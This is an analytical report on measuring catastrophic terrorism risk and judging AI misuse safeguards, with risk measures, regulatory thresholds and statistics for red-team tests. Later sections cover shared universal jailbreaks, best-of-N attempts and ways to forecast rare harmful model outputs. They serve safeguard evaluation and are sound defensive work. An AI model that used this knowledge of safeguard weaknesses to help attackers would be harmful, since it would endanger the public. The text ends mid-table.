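Safeguard A, which mostly stops novices, prevents far fewer expected deaths than safeguard B, which mostly stops capable attackers. Value at risk, a standard measure in finance that includes severity, can still make A look better.

The table applies several measures to one example, in which novices carry out an average of 0.95 attacks a year that kill ten people each, and capable attackers carry out an average of 0.05 a year that kill 10,000 each. The calculations assume that attacks are independent and occur at constant rates.

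| | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual casualties | 510 | 450 | 59 |
| Yearly chance of an attack with at least 10 deaths | 63% | 8.8% | 58% |
| Yearly chance of an attack with at least 10,000 deaths | 4.9% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Value at risk, 95th percentile | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Value at risk, 99th percentile | 10,020 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
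| Severity-weighted blocking rate | – | 12% | 89% |

### Expected casualties and exceedance probabilities

Expected annual casualties weight every possible death by its probability, so they include large attacks, however rare. But they are hard to estimate. Without safeguards, 98% of the total is the rate of capable attacks multiplied by their severity. If the estimate of either number is too low by half, the estimated total is too low by almost half.

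The average also doesn't match the death toll in any actual year. About ten people die in the 95% of years without a capable attack, and at least 10,000 die in the other 5%.

An exceedance probability is easier to interpret. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of at least one capable attack is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. But the choice of severity threshold can reverse the ranking of A and B. A looks far better than B at a threshold of ten deaths, where every attack counts, but far worse at any threshold from 11 to 10,000 deaths, where only capable attacks count.

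The yearly chance of at least 10,000 deaths, like the measure in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, counts a death toll far above the threshold the same as one just above it. If each capable attack killed 100,000 people instead of 10,000, that chance would still be 4.9%, but expected casualties would be almost ten times as high.

### The exceedance curve

Engineers avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting an F-N curve, which shows F(N), the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people, for every N. Both axes are usually logarithmic. Under safeguard A, the frequency is 0.0925 attacks a year for N up to 10 and 0.045 for N from 11 to 10,000. Under safeguard B, the frequencies for the same ranges are 0.86 and 0.005, so the two curves cross just above ten deaths.

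Expected casualties are the sum of all the values on the curve:

expected annual casualties = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

This works because an attack that kills seven people counts once in each value from F(1) to F(7), seven times in all. For A, the sum is 10 × 0.0925 + 9,990 × 0.045 ≈ 450.

A safeguard whose curve is below another's at every N leads to fewer expected deaths, and it remains better however much extra weight someone gives to large attacks. The curves for A and B cross, so choosing between them requires a view on how much large attacks matter compared with small ones.

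The far end of an F-N curve often depends on an assumption. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, needed curves for every flood-prone area in the Netherlands before detailed analyses were ready. It assumed that the number of deaths in a flood follows an exponential distribution, which matched the three detailed curves available. For deaths from terrorism, the same assumption would remove almost the whole tail. A plotted line looks the same where there are hundreds of observations and where there are none, so an analyst should show how the line changes under different tail models.

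### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at the 95th percentile is the smallest number of deaths that at least 95% of years do not exceed. Without safeguards, 95.1% of years have no capable attack, so the percentile falls just inside that group, at 50 deaths from five novice attacks. Deadlier capable attacks would not change this result, even if one killed a million people.

Safeguard A lowers the 95th percentile from 50 deaths to 10, and B lowers it only to 30, so A ranks higher by value at risk even though it prevents far fewer deaths. B ranks higher at the 99th percentile, because capable attacks happen in more than 1% of years under A and in less than 1% under B. Small errors in the estimated rates can matter as much as the choice of percentile. With 5.2 capable attacks a century instead of 5, the 95th percentile without safeguards rises from 50 deaths to 10,000.

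Expected shortfall is the average number of deaths in the worst years, here the worst 5%. Without safeguards, capable attacks kill 500 people a year on average, and all of those deaths fall in the worst 5% of years, so the average in those years is about 500 / 0.05 = 10,000. The average is about 450 / 0.05 = 9,000 for A and about 1,000 for B.

These figures are close to 20 times the expected annual casualties, because almost all deaths in the example happen in the worst 5% of years. In such cases, expected shortfall ranks safeguards in the same order as expected casualties and depends on the same uncertain estimates. It is more informative when routine attacks kill many people every year, because those deaths could make a change in the worst years hard to see in expected casualties.

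### Blocking rates that include severity

A severity-weighted blocking rate counts each blocked attack in proportion to the deaths it would have caused:

deaths that blocked attacks would have caused / deaths that all attacks would have caused

This fraction equals the proportional cut in expected deaths, 12% for A and 89% for B, as long as blocked attackers do nothing else. A developer can't observe its numerator or its denominator, and would have to estimate how many people each blocked user might have killed.

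Test designers can use rough weights instead, as Tech Against Terrorism does when it gives graver subjects more weight. But the weights must reflect how widely death tolls vary. A scale that adds one point for every tenfold increase in deaths gives 1 point to an attack that kills ten people and 4 points to one that kills 10,000. With those weights, the blocking rate is 80% for A and 24% for B, which ranks them in the wrong order. B scores higher only if a capable attack has more than about 20 times the weight of a novice attack, and in the example a capable attack kills 1,000 times as many people.

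### Infinite means and assumed caps

If severity follows a power law with α at or below 2 and no cap on deaths, expected casualties and expected shortfall are infinite, and the severity-weighted blocking rate may be undefined. A cap gives all three finite values, but those values depend on where the cap is set. Exceedance probabilities, the F-N curve and value at risk are finite even without a cap.

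The probability that an attack kills at least a given number of people also changes less than mean severity does when the assumed maximum death toll changes. With α = 1.93, raising that cap from 10,000 deaths to a billion more than triples mean severity, but the chance that an attack kills at least 1,000 people rises only from about one in 700 to one in 620.

An analyst can keep some of the information in an average by counting each attack's deaths only up to a stated limit. If the limit is 10,000, an attack that kills a million people counts as 10,000 deaths. With α = 1.93, the average is then about 14 deaths per attack, whether the largest possible attack kills a million people or a billion. The analyst would report this average with the chance that an attack exceeds the limit, which is about one in 5,200. Reporting both figures keeps what we can learn from past attacks separate from what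 depends on assumptions about unprecedented ones.

Comparing safeguards may not require a mean. If a safeguard stops the same share of attacks at every severity, the whole F-N curve falls by that share, whatever the cap on deaths per attack. A safeguard that stops different shares at different severities is harder to assess because its estimated effect depends on the cap. With α = 1.93, the safeguard described earlier, which stops every attack with one death but only half of those with 1,000, cuts expected deaths by 62% if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people and by 33% if the cap is a billion. Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one cap.

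Economists have a similar problem with catastrophic losses. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* calls cost-benefit analysis based on expected utility fragile, because the result can depend heavily on the assumed distribution. It derives conditions on the utility function that keep the relevant averages finite under heavy tails. For deaths, one way to guarantee a finite average would be to cap the harm counted for any attack, but this would mean treating further deaths as unimportant beyond some point, which few people would accept.

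### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of chemical plants, dams and flood defences have long had to decide how much risk of a large disaster is acceptable. Many compare an F-N curve with a criterion line, which sets a maximum frequency for each number of deaths:

F(n) ≤ C / n^s

C sets the height of the line on logarithmic axes, and s sets its slope. With s = 1, events with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and with s = 2 they must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* calls a line with s = 1 risk-neutral and one with s = 2 risk-averse.

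*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one point on such a line. HSE proposes to treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements there, ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

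The Dutch line for hazardous installations is 10⁻³/n² a year. The table compares it with the British point, extended here into a line with a slope of 1.

| Deaths in one accident | British point with slope 1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

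The Dutch line began as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. Regulators later applied it to much larger plants, although *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* points out that the cost of reducing risk varies widely between sites.

The line was a reference value and not a hard legal limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* by NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that the Environment and Planning Act replaces the group risk test with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. The Act took effect on 1 January 2024, the date given in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023). Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*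 shows, however, that the province kept the reference value by writing it into its own policy rules for the new Act.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed another way to penalise large disasters, this time for a whole country:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly total, k is a measure of risk aversion with a proposed value of 3, and β is lower for risks that people don't choose. To see the effect, compare a 1% yearly chance of one death with a 0.01% chance of 100. Both mean 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. (TU Delft gives 0.1 for both, because its formula for the variance multiplies by the number of deaths instead of its square.)

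With k = 3, the left-hand side of the committee's formula is about 7,200 without safeguards, 6,800 with A and 2,200 with B. B reduces it by 70% but reduces expected deaths by 89%, because the standard deviation falls only with the square root of the rate. An uncapped power law with α = 2.4 has an infinite standard deviation, so no level of risk would satisfy the formula.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

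A curve passes the test only if it stays on or below the criterion line everywhere, so the result depends on the curve's highest point relative to the line. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such tests can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. They prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents.

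Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, shows how much a test based on one point can miss. He compares two systems that just meet a line with s = 1 and C = 0.01. In one, every accident kills the same number of people, and expected deaths are 0.01 a year. The other's curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000, and its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

The test treats the two systems as equally acceptable, even though the second causes 7.5 times as many expected deaths. The problem is worse for heavy tails. A curve that follows a line with a slope of 1 is a power law with a tail exponent of 1 (α = 2), so a line with that slope and no cut-off can permit infinite expected deaths. A curve that follows the Dutch line indefinitely, however, adds up to only about 0.0016 expected deaths a year.

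Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of how a criterion line can be inconsistent. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Both are exactly at the limit under the line 1/n, which allows at most 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. The two together should then be exactly at a limit of 2/n, but they have 0.11 accidents a year with at least ten deaths, only 55% of the 0.2 allowed. Under the original line, the pair would fail, although each system passes alone.

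HSE admits that F-N curves have drawbacks but finds them helpful "if used sensibly" and "in the absence of much else". It presents its criteria as guidelines that apply directly only to major industrial installations. HSE also notes that a rule based only on costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, while society may consider some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* describes F-N charts as the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

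HSE's reply gives a reason to have a limit in addition to an average, but it does not justify using criterion lines to rank options. It is better to compare two safeguards by their whole curves or their expected casualties.

### Whether one large attack is worse than many small ones

One attack that kills 10,000 people causes as many deaths as 1,000 attacks that kill ten each. Measured by expected casualties, the two are equally bad. Under a rule that squares the number of deaths in each attack, which is how Høj interprets a criterion line with a slope of 2, the single attack is 1,000 times worse than the smaller ones combined.

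One argument for giving extra weight to deaths in large attacks is that a large disaster does damage beyond the deaths themselves. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* notes that many small accidents can pass largely unnoticed, while one with many deaths "can shock a nation". A very large attack could also overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community or start a war. The argument against extra weight is that each victim loses as much in a small attack as in a large one. If a government spends more to prevent a death in a large attack than in a small one, the same budget may save fewer people.

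Høj tests a slope by calculating the monetary value it implies for each death. If preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 values each death in a 100-death accident at 700 million. The accident's implied cost is then about 69 billion francs higher than if each death were valued at 7 million. On the same basis, an attack with 10,000 deaths would count as a loss of 700 trillion francs, more than seven times Høj's figure for yearly world output. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using a slope to represent them.

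This approach seems better for attacks too. An analyst can estimate the harm from overwhelmed hospitals or economic disruption and add it to the deaths, and other people can dispute the estimate. A slope combines all of these effects in one exponent that is hard to check. But some concerns are hard to quantify. HSE mentions the fear of irreversible effects on future generations, and says there are no generally agreed weights for such things.

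Some specialists also reject the idea that all reasonable risk aversion must fit expected utility theory. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) develops an approach that goes back to the early nuclear safety specialist Farmer, for cases where prevention can make an accident less likely but not less severe. Momal's formulation goes beyond expected utility theory, and he tried to estimate how much aversion a panel of nuclear safety professionals perceived in this formulation. Such an estimate is evidence about the profession's attitudes but doesn't show whether they are justified.

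The dispute over how to weight deaths makes almost no difference for A and B. If harm is proportional to deaths, A reduces it by 12% and B by 89%. If deaths are squared, the reductions are 10% and 90%. The dispute would matter if capable attacks killed 200 people each. A and B would then each cut expected deaths by about 51%, but with deaths squared, A would reduce harm by 14% and B by 86%.

Squaring also makes the result depend more on the assumed cap on deaths. With α = 2.4, raising the cap from 10,000 to a million barely changes mean severity but multiplies the mean of squared severity by about 16. Anyone who gives large attacks extra weight therefore needs to know even more about the part of the distribution with the least data.

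### Severity thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Laws on AI have begun to use casualty counts to define which risks they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Casper and his co-authors use similar figures to define a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident, and he told the Harvard Gazette that the figures came from "certain frontier AI laws".

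Other thresholds differ widely. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's. Under the European Union's AI Act, one death can be enough for a "serious incident". OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023.

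If attacks follow a power law with α = 2.4, only about one in 66 of those that kill at least 50 people kills at least 1,000. A company that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths could therefore meet its own definition of safety while its model contributed to several incidents that count as catastrophic under California's 50-death threshold.

A threshold of 50 deaths correctly distinguishes between A and B, because novice attacks fall below it and capable attacks fall above it. But it counts all attacks above it equally. Attacks that kill at least 50 people kill 175 on average with α = 2.4, 550 with α = 2.1, and about 1,500 with α = 1.93 and a cap of a billion deaths. Including serious injuries also changes which attacks the measure covers, since an attack like the one on the Tokyo underground injures far more people than it kills.

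These definitions specify how much harm counts as catastrophic or severe, but none sets a maximum probability for such harm.

### Adding a probability to the threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes thresholds that combine severity with likelihood. A threshold might limit how much a model may raise the yearly chance that criminals cause a stated amount of damage. It can be a single expected value or several pairs of severity and probability, like points on an F-N line. Regulators of other industries seem to prefer several pairs for deaths. Several pairs work better for rare, large attacks because a developer could not offset a higher chance of a catastrophe with fewer small attacks.

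They recommend that a company using these thresholds first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm could occur to work out which AI capabilities would push risk above that level without further safeguards. The company would base its day-to-day decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release by themselves.

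Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the limits used in other industries differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Neither industry offers benefits much like those of AI, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly.

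The scope of a threshold matters as much as its level:

- For harms that also occur without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the *added* risk, in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the example, A lowers the yearly chance of a capable attack by 0.5 percentage points and B by 4.4.
- The added risk depends on the baseline, which might or might not include competitors' models. If every company treats its rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.
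- A limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.
- Separate limits for separate dangers add up. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three.

The last problem also arises between companies. If ten developers are each allowed to add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined increase could approach one in 1,000. The Dutch committee dealt with this by deriving the limit for each site from a national limit and the number of sites. This method is harder to apply to AI models because attackers can move between them, so the risks from different companies don't simply add up.

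A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, and that different assessors judge different steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues likewise argue that regulators could set limits on expected harm, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their own cyber models yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still looks for unresolved problems in how risk criteria are set and how people decide which risks to accept.

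### What each measure requires

| Measure | What it shows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual casualties | Average deaths a year, including those from very rare attacks | The rate and mean severity of attacks, and a cap if α is 2 or below |
| Exceedance probability | Chance of at least one attack above a stated size | A threshold, a period and the rate of attacks above the threshold |
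| F-N curve | Frequency of attacks at every size, and whether one safeguard is better throughout | The rate of attacks at each size, with a tail model beyond the data |
| Value at risk | Deaths in a bad year, with no information about worse ones | A percentile and the distribution of yearly deaths up to it |
| Expected shortfall | Average deaths in the worst years | The same tail estimates as expected casualties, and a chosen share of years |
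| Severity-weighted blocking rate | Share of expected deaths that blocking prevents, if blocked attackers give up | The number of deaths that blocked and unblocked attacks would have caused |
| Average deaths up to a limit, with the chance of exceeding it | Harm within the range of experience, separate from the chance of something larger | A limit, severity data up to it and an estimate of the chance beyond it |
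| Risk threshold | Whether estimated risk is acceptable | Agreed pairs of severity and probability, a baseline and estimates that outsiders can check |

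## What evidence can show that a safeguard reduces the largest harms

A limit on the chance of a catastrophe is useful only if someone can check whether a safeguard keeps a model within it. Attack records can reveal a change in the rate of common attacks within a year or two, but they would take centuries to reveal a change in the rate of catastrophes. Tests of the model give faster results, but they measure harmful answers rather than deaths.

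### What attack records can show

Suppose an average year has 20 successful attacks and a new safeguard halves the rate. If attacks are independent, only about 1% of years without the safeguard would have 10 or fewer, so a count that low is good evidence that the rate fell. With the safeguard, 58% of years would have 10 or fewer attacks. Over two years, the chance of an equally convincing result (25 or fewer attacks instead of the usual 40) rises to 89%.

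Rare catastrophes can't be checked this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% with more capable AI, and at 0.4% if AI safeguards and DNA screening were added. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, because 0.985¹⁹⁸ is about 0.05.

Twenty years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower risk. Such a period has a 74% chance of occurring at the higher risk and a 92% chance at the lower one, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely would raise their probability for the lower risk from 50% to 56%. It would take about 270 years without an epidemic to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1, and a single epidemic would offset the evidence from about 120 of those years.

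Between these extremes, the waiting time grows quickly with severity. The table assumes that 100 attacks a year kill at least ten people and that severity follows a power law with α = 2.4. The last column shows how long it takes, on average, to accumulate 20 attacks, the number in the first example.

| Deaths in one attack | Average number a year | Years for 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100 | 0.2 |
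| 100 or more | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.16 | 126 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.006 | 3,200 |

The best practical argument for counting common attacks is that a government can find out within a few years that a measure isn't working and change it. Evidence about attacks that kill thousands would come too late to act on.

Even for common attacks, the 1% figure is too low, because attacks cluster. If clustering makes the variance of the yearly count three times its mean, the chance of 10 or fewer attacks without any safeguard rises to about 9% (under a negative binomial distribution). A real fall in attacks may also have a cause other than the safeguard. Terrorist attacks worldwide halved between 2014 and 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI safeguards. To attribute a fall to a safeguard, an analyst would need a comparison group, such as similar attacks in which the attackers did not use AI.

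### When common attacks are a fair proxy

The number of common attacks is a fair proxy for the largest harms if a safeguard stops about the same share of both. That condition is most plausible when the same people carry out small and large attacks with the same kind of help. A group that usually kills five people with a bomb may one day kill 100, and a safeguard that denies it technical advice could prevent both attacks.

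Analysts can partly check whether a safeguard reduces the largest harms by counting attacks of moderate severity. If deadly attacks fall from 2,000 a year to 1,000, and 8% of them used to kill at least ten people, a safeguard that works equally well at every severity should reduce attacks that kill at least ten from about 160 to 80. If there are still 160, the safeguard isn't reducing the deadlier attacks. The check works only at severities that are common enough to count, so it can reveal a problem but can't show that the largest attacks have also become rarer.

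Common attacks are a poor proxy for the largest harms when those harms involve different people, weapons or kinds of help. A fall in AI-assisted stabbings is almost no evidence that a safeguard prevents biological attacks. Foiled plots and arrests might provide some of the missing evidence, because serious attempts are more frequent than successes. But a rise in foiled plots could mean that more people are attempting attacks or that the police are catching a larger share of those who do.

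### Reporting tests by attacker, stage and severity

Red-teamers can test a safeguard before anyone attacks, but the overall blocking rate they measure depends on whom they recruit. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts by novices and 20% of attempts by experts. Its overall blocking rate would be 91% in a test with 900 novice attempts and 100 expert attempts, but 60% in a test with 500 of each.

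Reporting results separately for each tier of attacker, defined by skill, time and budget, avoids this problem. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses a more detailed version of this approach. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as one from the model without safeguards. Whenever the developer would have banned a red-teamer during the main test, it adds time to their record instead. To measure how long a ban would delay an attacker, a second team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

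Evaluations also need to report results separately for each stage of an attack. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a safeguard blocks 90% of requests about the three easy stages and 30% about the hardest one, for an average of 75%. If attackers can manage the easy stages without AI, the safeguard stops only 30% of those attackers. A safeguard that blocks 30% of requests about the easy stages and 90% about the hardest averages only 45% but stops 90% of the same attackers.

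Developers can also report separate rates by the severity of the task. If they give one rate for advice on simple weapons and another for advice on weapons that could kill thousands, readers can weight each by how much they think it matters.

Even detailed test results are not estimates of harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. They say future research needs to find validated ways to infer real-world risk from laboratory tests. They also point out that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events, which can matter a great deal for safeguards.

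### How much a test without failures rules out

If a safeguard fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A safeguard that passes 300 tests may still fail 1% of the time, and one that passes 3,000 may fail 0.1% of the time. If people make a million harmful requests a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful answers.

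Many tests are far smaller once the results are split up. In Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark, there were only three or four responses per model for each kind of misuse. Four refusals out of four are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. (The rule of three is inaccurate for such a small n, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

No realistic number of tests can rule out the rarest failures directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average if a model answers a million queries a day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it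 appears is about 10%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 100 requests, each in 30 different wordings. If the model refuses one wording, it is more likely to refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same request, the standard correction for clustered data gives

effective number of tests = 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

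The highest plausible failure rate is then 1.5%, about 15 times the figure for 3,000 independent tests.

### Adaptive attackers and shared jailbreaks

The assumption of independence fails for real attackers because they learn from failed attempts and share what they find. Once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone's chance of success rises at the same time.

Two hypothetical safeguards each face 100 attackers a year and stop 99% of them on average. With the first, each attacker has an independent 1% chance of getting through. With the second, there is a 1% chance each year that a universal jailbreak becomes public and all 100 attackers get through; otherwise, none do.

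| | Independent failures | Shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who get through each year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody gets through | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that at least ten get through | Less than one in a million | 1% |

Expected deaths are the same under the two safeguards if the attackers and their chances of success are otherwise the same. But 300 tests without a failure are much weaker evidence for the second safeguard. If the testers ran them all before anyone found the jailbreak, the tests count as a single observation. The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent teams searched for a jailbreak, and for how long.

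A shared jailbreak can also change which attackers the safeguard stops. Before the jailbreak is published, the safeguard may stop most novices and few experts. Afterwards, it stops the two groups at much more similar rates. Results for novices should therefore include a test in which they receive a working jailbreak that somebody else found.

The speed of repairs is part of the safeguard. If a new universal jailbreak appears four times a year and each one works for five days, the model is exposed for 5.5% of the year. Repairing each within a day cuts this to 1.1%. These percentages understate the opportunity for a group willing to wait, which has an 86% chance of seeing at least one new jailbreak in any six months. But a project that needs months of advice gains little from a jailbreak that works for one day.

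### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Researchers have tried to overcome the limits of small tests by extrapolating. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's replies vary. A request that usually meets a refusal may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and that chance contains more information than a single reply. Their method has four steps:

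1. Take a sample of requests and estimate each one's chance p of producing the harmful output.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest request's chance of producing a harmful answer. If that chance is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for the riskiest of 100 requests and one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest of 1,000, the factor is two-thirds, because the exponent goes from −9 to −6. The forecast is then one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests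 and about one in 460 for the riskiest of 100,000.

To test the forecasts, they generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. As with deaths from terrorism, the results depended heavily on the choice of tail. A log-normal model did worse, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

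These results cover only attackers who do not adapt, and they assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. Most also estimate the chance that a model produces one particular harmful sentence, which is a rough stand-in for useful help. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, whereas popular models handle billions of requests.

For the first step, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

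They also found that an innocent change of wording could raise the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. But the split was random, so both parts almost certainly contained versions of nearly every original request. Predicting the effect of a new kind of request would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of closed models rarely have.

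Extrapolating to repeated attempts requires a different method, because some requests are much easier than others and extra attempts at the hardest ones achieve little. The earlier figure of 64% for 20 attempts with a 5% chance each assumed that all attempts are equally likely to succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the differences between requests with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. If the average success rate is 5% and requests differ widely (beta parameters of 0.2 and 3.8), at least one of 20 attempts succeeds for only 32% of requests, and at least one of 1,000 succeeds for 68%.

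Their formula for going from n attempts to a larger number N is

share still blocked after N = share still blocked after n × (n/N)^k

where k comes from the fitted distribution. If 30% of requests are still blocked after 100 attempts and k is 0.4, about 12% will be blocked after 1,000. In tests on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreak methods and two models, the formula predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts from the first 100 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points, partly because it assumed that a request that had failed 100 times would always fail. The tests also showed that first attempts can be a poor basis for comparison, since one jailbreak method started behind another but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. But the formula still treats attempts at the same request as independent, so it doesn't describe someone who learns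 from each refusal.

Small samples can also give misleading estimates of a tail's shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how toxic a model's replies were with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to change the shape of the tail by 0.28, which for death tolls would be the difference between an α of about 2.5 and about 2.0. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The tails also looked heavy when Zhou used toxicity scores between 0 and 1, but light after a transformation that removed those limits.

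Zhou's sample-size formula shows how hard it would be to detect a change in the severity of attacks. Suppose a safeguard lowered α for terrorist attacks from 2.4 to 2.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an analyst would need roughly 5,000 attacks above the threshold both before and after the change. Clauset and Woodard's data included 994 such attacks over 40 years.

Other researchers estimate how likely a model is to exceed a stated level of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten passes a first level, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, the chance of passing four levels is one in 10,000. Their method does not need access to a model's weights. They applied it to excessively long or repetitive replies, not misuse. Their prompts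 come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results do not estimate how often a behaviour happens in real use.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared forecasts of a model's undesired behaviour with its behaviour in real use. To make the forecasts, they took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. For three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. For that model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would not change, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Such a check could show whether a safeguard works on ordinary traffic, but a rare, determined attacker may not appear in the sample.

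"Tail risk" can mean either a very small chance of a harmful answer or a very large number of deaths, and forecasting the chance of a harmful answer does not estimate the number of deaths.

### A reporting sheet for a hypothetical safeguard

A developer can combine test results with explicit assumptions about harm. In an invented example, red-teamers simulate whole misuse attempts at three tiers. Each tier's share of harm counts only harm from attacks that would fail without the model's help.

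| | Novices | Trained individuals | Expert-backed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | No relevant training | Science degree | Specialists, including in jailbreaks |
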